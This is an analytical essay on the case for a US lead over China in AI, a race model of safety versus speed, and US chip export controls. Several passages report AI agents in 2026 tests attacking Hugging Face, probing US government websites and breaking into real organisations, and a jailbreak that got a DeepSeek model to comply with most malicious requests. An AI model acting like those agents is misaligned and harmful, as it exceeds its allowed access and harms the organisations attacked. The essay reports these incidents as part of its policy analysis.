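Anthropic starts from the claim that compute decides who has the best models. It accepts that talent, data and algorithms matter, but argues that none of them is much use without enough compute. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on chips, so the country with more chips should also end up with better algorithms. Anthropic expects this effect to grow as AI models do more of the research.

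Chinese models are nevertheless only about seven months behind. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, to American chips that Chinese companies use in foreign data centres, and to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. It accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs.

The second premise is that the United States can achieve a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closes off these routes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives this some support, estimating that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers couldn't follow the United States. That is near the bottom of Anthropic's range. But the estimate covers much more than distillation. Chinese developers also save compute by using methods that American companies have already proven,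 and they pick up ideas from blog posts and San Francisco house parties. No export control will stop that, so a lead near 24 months would probably also require a much wider compute gap.

Anthropic then argues that close races weaken precautions, because companies would release models sooner with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is plausible, but most of the evidence in the paper concerns how careful Chinese developers are. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's refusals) on one of DeepSeek's models, which then complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are reasons to worry about Chinese models, but they don't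 show that American companies take fewer precautions when Chinese ones get closer.

The fourth premise is that a large lead improves the prospects for talks with China about AI safety, because Washington would have more to offer or withhold. Anthropic gives no example of this. A weaker party may concede more, but it may also stall until it has caught up, or suspect that the rules are meant to keep it behind.

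Finally, Anthropic argues that democracies should set the rules for AI. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, which limits how far they can go. AI could do much of that work, and Anthropic cites the surveillance of Xinjiang as an early version. This argument is serious and could be true even if a lead did nothing to prevent accidents. However, in Anthropic's preferred future every frontier developer is in the United States, so other democracies would help set the rules only if the US government let them.

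Anthropic would gain commercially from nearly everything it recommends. A law against distillation would protect its models from cheap copies, American AI exports would bring it customers, and tighter chip controls would hold back some of its competitors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, began calling for a slowdown in September, and its shares went on sale to the public in November. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race and preparing for the sale when he began making that call.

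ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of refusing to consider evidence against its position. The accusation is too harsh on the subject of compute, because Anthropic answers the objections that controls will speed up China's chip industry or push its developers to innovate. It is fairer on the subject of bargaining.

### The 2024 version

Leopold Aschenbrenner had made much of the same case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays he published after OpenAI fired him from its safety team. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to give its owner a military advantage like the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He thought that if the United States led by only two months, it would have to develop superintelligence as fast as possible and hope for the best. A two-year lead would let it "cash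 in" part of the lead, for instance by pausing for six months at a critical moment to check that the systems were safe.

Aschenbrenner thought a treaty was unrealistic while the race was close, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. He wanted the United States to offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

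He was less confident than Anthropic that a shortage of compute would hold China back. He thought China could probably make enough adequate chips and would build power stations much faster than the United States, so he worried most about theft of algorithms and model weights. The chip shortages that Chinese developers have since reported suggest he underestimated the effect of the controls. Aschenbrenner also has money at stake. According to a reading guide from Aalborg University, he later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion.

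### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the idea that close races are dangerous into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team's payoff is:

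- 1 if it wins and its AI is safe
- 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI is safe
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it

The letter e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by a gap D. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety level to just below s − D, where s is the leader's. It then wins, with an expected payoff of about s − D. If it stays back, the leader wins and the follower can expect (1 − e)s. So the follower stays back only if

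s − D ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. If the leader were any more careful than that, the follower would overtake it. The leader's safety level is therefore D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result without spelling out the inequality.

| Enmity (e) | Gap (D) | Leader's safety level (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
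| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 67% |

The leader in the top row can't do better. If it tried a safety level of 0.8, for example, the follower would gain by overtaking. The follower could do so with a safety level just under 0.6 and expect a payoff of nearly 0.6, while staying behind would give it 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.5 removes the danger, as Anthropic's argument requires, but so does cutting enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 with the gap unchanged. Since the safety level is the gap divided by enmity, the model supports reducing enmity as much as widening the lead. In the bottom row, the leader widens its gap by half but nearly doubles enmity in the process, and ends up less safe than before.

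Armstrong and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce enmity, including sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They give all teams the same enmity, but the e in the inequality is the follower's, which here is how bad the Chinese government thinks a safe American victory would be. Anthropic writes at length about how bad a Chinese victory would be for everyone else, but this does not directly affect the follower's choice.

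The gap has no unit in the model, but it can be converted to time. A gap of 1 is the lead a team gains by dropping every precaution. If full precautions delay a team by 14 months, a seven-month lead is a gap of 0.5, which is enough for complete safety when enmity is 0.5. If they delay it by ten years, a two-year lead is a gap of only 0.2.

The argument therefore depends heavily on how long it takes to make AI safe, and people who worry about the same dangers disagree about this. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. On that view, Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months looks about right. Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. He concludes that the United States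 probably can't slow down for that long without an international agreement, because its lead is much shorter.

In the model, the gap that matters is between the first team and the second, whatever country they are in. The leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and a two-year lead over China would leave them just as close. Adding teams also raises the risk. If capabilities are public and fall randomly between 0 and 1, and enmity is 0.5, the average chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formula is 42% with two teams and 67% with five. Commercial rivals may hate losing to each other less than hostile states do, which would lower the risk, but a lead over China doesn't by itself remove the pressure on American companies to hurry.

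The model assumes that the first powerful AI settles everything, which fits Aschenbrenner's view much better than Anthropic's. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest instead. Without a finish line, a lead only delays the follower's dangerous models by a year or two. The value of that delay depends on what other people do with it, such as fixing the software that those models could attack.

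### Do leaders use a lead to be careful?

In the model, the leader spends its whole lead on safety because winning by a large margin is worth no more than winning by a small one. Real companies and governments can also use a lead to earn more money, gain military power or get further ahead. Their actions in 2026 give some idea of which use they prefer.

In July, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI responded by pausing part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and holding back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026) and an Axios report. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had more broadly paused training of its most capable models after agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only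 when confident that it had additional safeguards. Anthropic, whose models had broken into real organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These companies stopped while in a close race with each other, so a close race doesn't make caution impossible. But they stopped after things had gone wrong, so their example is better evidence that companies become careful because of frightening incidents than because of a lead.

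Amodei's September essay was partly a response to the Hugging Face attack. His other reason was that AI models had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which he feared could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
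2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips and American models so that China wouldn't overtake the United States during the slowdown. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a tension between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. The two aims are compatible if the restrictions slow China more than the United States slows itself, but that would be hard to achieve with controls that have so far left such a short gap between the two countries.

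At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a leading company delaying training before anything forced it to.

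Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a site of doubtful reliability, quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay "very substantial". It reports his estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between about a tenth and a quarter of that lead. The delay held Anthropic back, but the American lead as a whole didn't shrink by six weeks, because other companies kept going. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Investors don't seem to have thought the delay would hurt Anthropic much. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement.

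Anthropic also promised that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. It is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei himself says would make a real difference. He would presumably reply that a company acting alone can't go much further without dropping out of the race, which is why he wants a law.

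Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still thinks leading is worthwhile because the leading company has the most influence on how others behave. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators supports this claim, though Google's run of releases suggests that the influence has limits.

The US government has been less willing than the companies to use the lead to slow down. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there. This is a problem for Anthropic's argument that governments will regulate more readily when they have a secure lead, because a president who values the lead may treat any regulation as a threat to it. Anthropic could reply that the current lead is too small to test the theory,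 but that would be more convincing if the company said how large a lead would be enough.

Slowing down may shrink the lead less than Trump assumes. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese developers rely on recent American models, so when American companies hold new ones back, they have less to learn from. If following the United States saves Chinese developers six months, delaying American releases by an extra six months could leave the capability gap about the same. Limits on American companies' compute or research methods would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. If that is right, the United States could be more cautious now, before it has a lead of 12 to 24 months.

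### Does seeking a lead make China more hostile?

American leaders have described the contest in terms that give a rival little reason to accept second place. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and the New Indian Express quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". If Chinese leaders believe the same about an American victory, their enmity in the model is close to 1. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop, but asks how China would react if America got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

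Aschenbrenner himself expected strong incentives to strike first during the race, for example by disabling an opponent's data centres before that opponent pulled too far ahead. He proposed offering China a deal to prevent this, but only once it was clear that China had lost. A government that would consider a desperate attack needs that reassurance earlier.

There is some sign that pursuing a lead has made cooperation harder. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's September essay an attempt to hold back China's AI, preserve American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance. An editorial in a state newspaper is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think, and the paper might have been just as hostile to a proposal without chip controls. But a call for safety that also asks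 for tighter controls on China makes that accusation easy.

On the other hand, China agreed in September 2026, after almost four years of chip controls, to set up a hotline with the United States for reporting AI incidents. Hostility over chips evidently didn't prevent the agreement, and it didn't require the commanding lead that Anthropic thinks would help, since the gap was still well under two years.

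The New Indian Express also describes a newer race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which losing control of AI can be worse than losing the race. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. This is an argument for telling China about dangerous incidents, perhaps through the hotline. Armstrong and colleagues leave this option out because the teams in their model already agree on how bad a disaster would be.

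### The case against racing

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage. But in that case, they argue, rivals might go to war to prevent it, a hurried project would be more likely to lose control of its AI, and a government that succeeded could use its new power against its own citizens. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it knew the other would too, and races only because it isn't sure. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would race even if it were certain of the other's restraint.

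The best reply is that trust requires some way of checking. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training a new AI model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. If neither side can tell what the other is doing, it is safer to be ahead than behind, so some lead is useful as insurance while governments work out how to inspect each other. This reply works less well for a very large lead, because the closer America gets to a decisive advantage, the more reason China has to do something drastic first. Anthropic can avoid part of this objection because it doesn't claim that a lead of 12 to 24 months would settle the contest.

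Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, doubts that there has been a race of this kind. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first, and that China has focused more on applying AI across its economy. He worries that talk of a race could start one and give American companies an argument against regulation.

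Anthropic's paper partly supports his description of China. It presents Beijing's main AI programme, AI+, as a push for adoption, but also points to China's skilled frontier developers and tens of billions of dollars of state investment in AI and chips. Aschenbrenner would add that the Chinese government might change its priorities quickly once it saw what was at stake. That possibility is a fair reason to prepare for a race, but it isn't evidence that China has already joined one, and a policy of seeking the largest possible lead could help persuade China to join.

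In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that governments racing to lead in AI are giving up safety rules for leads that won't last, and that if every country does this, they all end up with more dangerous AI. As evidence that leads are brief, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9% to 2% in about a year. He also disputes that deregulation speeds up innovation, saying that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for companies.

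Supporters of a lead can answer that performance scores on a single benchmark exaggerate how quickly China caught up. Measured in time, the gap hasn't closed since 2023, and even a short lead has some value if it has lasted for years. Anthropic can add that it wants more regulation of AI companies, including itself. Abiri's criticism applies better to Trump, who treats the lead as a reason not to slow down. But Anthropic's paper lends that position some support by making staying ahead of China a precondition for good terms with authoritarian states.

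### Safeguards and staying ahead are separate claims

The claim that AI needs safeguards is different from the claim that the United States, or Anthropic, should stay ahead. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that the danger of losing control is real. But the agents belonged to a company in the United States, which already had the lead, so the attack supports safeguards at the frontier and provides little evidence about China.

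Some people accept one claim without the other. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. The ban would bind American companies however far ahead they were. Trump wants the lead but has refused a slowdown, although his voluntary accord with AI companies encourages outside evaluation. Amodei wants both a lead and legal limits on what companies do with it.

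A longer lead would reduce the danger of an accident only if American companies used the extra time well, and so far they have used weeks rather than months. It would do more to reduce the danger that an authoritarian government gets the most powerful AI first. Rules that apply to every frontier developer in the United States would be a milder way to reduce the danger of accidents. Amodei's November proposals include mandatory testing, outside evaluators and a power to block unsafe models. None of these depends on a wider gap with China, though chip controls might make them easier to pass.

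Those proposals are fairly even-handed at home, since they would bind Anthropic along with its competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that established companies with many lawyers would write the rules and keep others out. Diario TI reports that the rules would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers his objection, but a new competitor would face them just as it became a serious threat. The proposals are much less even-handed internationally. American companies would slow down, but their own elected government could change the rules. Chinese companies would lose access to chips and models and have no say in the rules that caused it.

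Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, so the company can end them at any time. A law would at least give a public agency and Congress the chance to review the measures. Anthropic sets no such limit on the proposed lead over China, which it wants to keep growing through 2028. It doesn't say how large the lead would have to be before the United States could relax its controls.

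## Licensing the rest of the world: the 2025 quotas and the 2026 remote-access rule

A ban on selling chips to China doesn't stop a Chinese company from using American chips elsewhere. It can buy them through a foreign subsidiary, or rent chips in someone else's data centre and use them over the internet, which officials call remote access. The United States has twice tried to close these routes by extending licence requirements to buyers in other countries. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 covered almost the whole world, but BIS never enforced it. The Trump administration's rule of November 2026 is narrower and is now in force.

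### The Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration announced its AI diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) calls the rule "highly ambitious". BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed that requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries.

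The top group was the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. One condition barred them from renting outsiders enough computing power to train a very large model, so the framework already limited remote access. The bottom group was Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China, which remained under the existing near-ban. Every other country, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Brazil, was in the middle group.

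BIS gave each middle-group country a quota of 790 million TPP (chip speed multiplied by bit length) for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the quota was

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 H100s.

Each country's default quota would have been 50,000 H100s, the same for India as for Malta. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its quota and refuse them after that. A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could have its quota raised by up to 100%.

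Buyers could get chips outside the quota in two ways. Small orders needed only a notice to BIS, and data-centre operators could apply to become "validated end users", accepting security conditions in return for much larger shipments. An operator from the top group could build almost anywhere, but could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the top group and no more than 7% in any single country outside it. An American operator also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Operators from middle-group countries could get approval too, with a separate limit for each company in each country.

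| Limit | TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per customer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Default quota for a middle-group country, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same quota after security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| Approved middle-group operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved middle-group operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

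BIS set the operators' limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need. These limits were generous for companies that could get approval, but they would have made middle-group countries more dependent on foreign operators. An American cloud company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Poland, more than Poland's own default quota.

The framework also created the first US export control on model weights. It applied to closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. At about 40% of peak speed, which is typical for large training runs, 50,000 H100s can perform that many operations in about two months. A middle-group country could therefore have trained such a model by putting its whole quota into one cluster. BIS was counting on the frontier being well past that size by 2027.

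BIS would normally refuse licences to send controlled weights outside the top group, though companies from top-group countries could store them elsewhere under strict security. It exempted open-weight models, as well as any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, since there would be no reason to steal it. It put no new limits on using models over a network, so a company in Brazil could still have used the best American models without holding their weights.

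### Why BIS wanted a worldwide licence

BIS mainly argued that it could catch diversion only if it could examine sales everywhere, because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in various countries to buy controlled chips. Its argument about model weights was similar but stronger, since thieves can copy stolen weights without limit and remove the model's safeguards. BIS cited warnings from US intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security that advanced models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

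BIS also wanted to keep the largest training clusters in places it trusted. It reasoned that if the most advanced models spread in stages, governments would have time to understand each generation's risks and develop safeguards before the next one reached everyone. This resembles the argument that a lead improves safety, but here the lead would be over countries such as Switzerland as well as China. BIS also stated a further aim, American leadership in AI, which it said was a matter of national security under the Export Control Reform Act.

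Nvidia objected immediately. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, said that officials had drafted the rule in secret and that it would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. He also complained that it would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers, which was mostly wrong because the rule exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres. His argument about competitiveness was better, because a country that had used up its quota would have had a strong reason to buy from Huawei once Huawei had chips to spare.

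Allies in the middle group objected to their placement. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, although goods are supposed to move freely among all 27 in the single market. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO member that borders Russia and Ukraine, had the same default quota as countries with no security ties to the United States. BIS had said that it chose the top group's members for their measures against diversion and their likely use of AI to advance shared interests, but it didn't publish an assessment showing where Poland fell short.

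### From non-enforcement to repeal

The framework took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Days before that deadline, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and would rescind it. The new administration argued that the framework would burden American companies and harm relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

The announcement didn't change the regulations, and BIS took another eighteen months to repeal the framework. Until then, exporters had to work out which requirements still applied, because the framework had rewritten some older controls as well as adding new ones. Since November 2023, for instance, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend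 to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the framework's withdrawal had left this requirement in doubt. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied, because it was older than the framework. For a year, a seller could have believed that it no longer needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

BIS formally rescinded the framework on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that introduced its replacement.

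### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) for public inspection on 16 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule was published and took effect three days later. The rule uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

Its main control applies to suppliers of chips to overseas data centres. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In H100s, the threshold is

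12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758,

or about 750. With Nvidia's newer and faster B200, it is only about 330 chips.

That is a small part of a modern data centre, but still enough to train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which are as fast as H100s at 16-bit arithmetic. With 758 such chips, that would take about five months, and training a model with 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. The threshold therefore allows the training of models roughly like those of late 2024, but a Chinese company that wants to train a frontier model abroad will need a data centre whose supplier has a licence.

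According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the threshold also applies to "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share computing resources over a network, so dividing the work among such sites doesn't avoid the limit. The rule also covers indirect access, such as when a Singaporean company rents the chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company.

Suppliers must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies or individuals directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use. The presumption prevents suppliers from protecting themselves by not asking, but it may also lead them to turn away small operators that can't afford to investigate who owns their customers.

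The remote-access rule also covers chips already installed, because US export rules treat a change in how a foreign buyer uses an item as a new transfer, even if nobody moves it. A Malaysian data centre that bought its chips years ago for a local bank may need permission from the US government before it rents them to a Chinese AI company. According to National Law Review (2026), data centres already renting out more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

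The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. The exemption requires a report to BIS and should help Chinese shopping and social media companies. It may be hard to enforce, because the same chips can rank videos one week and train a language model the next. An operator that monitors its customers' workloads could tell the difference, but BIS will probably have to rely on the operator's reports.

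Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, because BIS considers these countries unusually likely to be used for diversion. BIS reviews each application case by case, based on how well the country controls its own exports and cooperates with American enforcement. Chips for companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter sends monthly reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence to buy chips that Microsoft can install in Malaysia without one.

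The United Arab Emirates (UAE) isn't one of the five, but most shipments there also need a licence. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), BIS normally approves these applications, and exporters need no licence if the recipient and all end users are on BIS's list of pre-approved organisations. Holland & Knight describe these terms as a new requirement, while Legal 500 presents them as preserving favourable treatment that the UAE received in July 2026, but they agree on what exporters have to do. The UAE's terms are easier than the five countries', though its data centres are still subject to the limit on renting to Chinese companies.

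The rule creates a different problem for Israeli chip designers. It requires chip factories to get a licence before shipping certain advanced chips to any destination, unless BIS has approved or authorised the company that designed them. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised because of where they are based, so any that BIS hasn't already approved face immediate disruption. The requirement is meant to stop restricted companies from having their chips made through firms in other countries, and has little to do with remote access.

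### Can BIS license a service?

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the power to do all this. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was outside its rules, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it this power, which suggests that it thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives had passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not.

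The best defence of the rule is that it licenses chips rather than their rental. This is convincing for new shipments, because BIS has long been able to refuse an export based on how the buyer will use it. It is less convincing for chips installed years ago, when only the customer changes.

BIS has also reinterpreted an older rule, which requires a licence for chips sent abroad "for" a Chinese company. Holland & Knight report that BIS now says this has always covered data centres where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Earlier in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. That is close to BIS's threshold, but a company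 that relied on the earlier advice about renting could reasonably feel that BIS had changed the rules after the fact.

### Megaspeed and the timing of the rule

The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China in violation of US export controls, though the allegation remains unproven. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed. The *New York Times* reported that US authorities believe Chinese intelligence recruited the former Megaspeed executive. China rejects the report.

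If Megaspeed shipped chips to China, it broke rules that had existed for years, and the government needed better enforcement more than a new regulation. If it only rented chips in Malaysia to Chinese companies, much of that business may have been legal under BIS's earlier advice, a gap the new rule addresses. BIS could have acted against Megaspeed alone by putting it on the Entity List. Singh reports criticism of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not doing so in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

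Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, diplomatic concerns led the department to delay a restriction that the government considered necessary for security.

BIS, which will decide on licences case by case, apparently didn't want credit or blame for the rule. In its announcement, dated 15 November, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

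The rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet President Xi Jinping for the third time in 2026. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the controversy around Huang drove the decision. The rule could also have been meant as a bargaining chip, but nobody has produced evidence for that, and Trump had good reason to wait if he wanted a smooth summit. China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it violated understandings between the two governments.

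The timing raises doubts about how carefully officials chose the five countries and the threshold. The security case may still be sound, since a scandal can draw attention to a real problem.

### How much computing China rents

Singh cites an Institute for Progress estimate, first reported by Nikkei Asia, that Chinese companies could be renting a quarter of their AI computing power abroad by late 2026 and a third a year later. The think tank, which favours tighter controls, made these forecasts before the remote-access rule.

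Epoch AI counts chips by location, so its figure of about 10% for China's share of the world's AI compute leaves out these rented chips. If the Institute for Progress is roughly right, the American lead over China in compute that developers can use is smaller than Epoch AI's figure suggests.

Renting also gives Chinese companies access to better chips, because foreign data centres can buy the Blackwell chips that Nvidia can't sell to China. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group used Blackwell chips to develop their latest models. If the companies rented those chips, the November rule should make that harder. It would do much less to stop smuggling, because smugglers would probably lie in the customer checks.

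### How the two rules compare

The November 2026 rule addresses the risk of China getting around the chip controls more directly than the Diffusion Framework's quotas did. Its main limit depends on who uses the chips, whereas the quotas depended on where the buyer was based. A quota would have capped how many chips a middle-group country could divert, but a Chinese front company could have taken part of it while BIS refused a legitimate hospital that applied after it ran out.

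However, the framework addressed the risk of model weights being stolen, which the new rule does not. When BIS repealed the control on weights, it removed the only general licence requirement for sending the most advanced closed weights abroad, though it can still issue orders about particular models. BIS argued in 2025 that a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of a frontier model. If that is right, replacing the quotas did not justify dropping the protection for weights.

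BIS never enforced the framework, so there is no evidence of whether the quotas would have worked. The November rule also has little track record, and its effect will depend heavily on which licences BIS grants. Legal 500 notes that BIS hasn't explained what it will consider when it reviews data centres case by case, or what happens to a data centre that applies in time but has no licence when the 90 days run out. Chinese companies can also rent smaller amounts of compute from several unconnected data centres, which would work poorly for training one large model but well for serving a chatbot to customers.

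BIS says it wants to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, but the threshold counts almost all computing, including running finished models. A milder rule could require every large data centre to check its customers and file reports, and require licences only for large training runs. Renting suits this approach because the operator keeps the chips and can cut off a customer. The approach's main weakness is that the operator would have to notice a training run before the Chinese company downloads the finished weights, since cutting off access after that achieves little.

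Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the administration has considered H200 sales to China case by case since January. A chip in Shenzhen is much harder to monitor or switch off than the same chip in Singapore, so it is hard to see why renting an H200 should be more difficult than buying one. The administration can justify strict limits on renting Blackwell chips, which it doesn't let China buy.

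Both rules put the burden mainly on foreign companies and favour American ones. The framework let American operators build abroad but required them to keep half their computing power in the United States. The November rule exempts them from the licences for the five countries, but not from the limit on renting to China. The security argument for the exemption is that the US government can more easily inspect an American company's records and punish its executives. But the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over their local competitors, and Malaysia could reasonably ask for evidence that American companies are less likely to let chips go missing.

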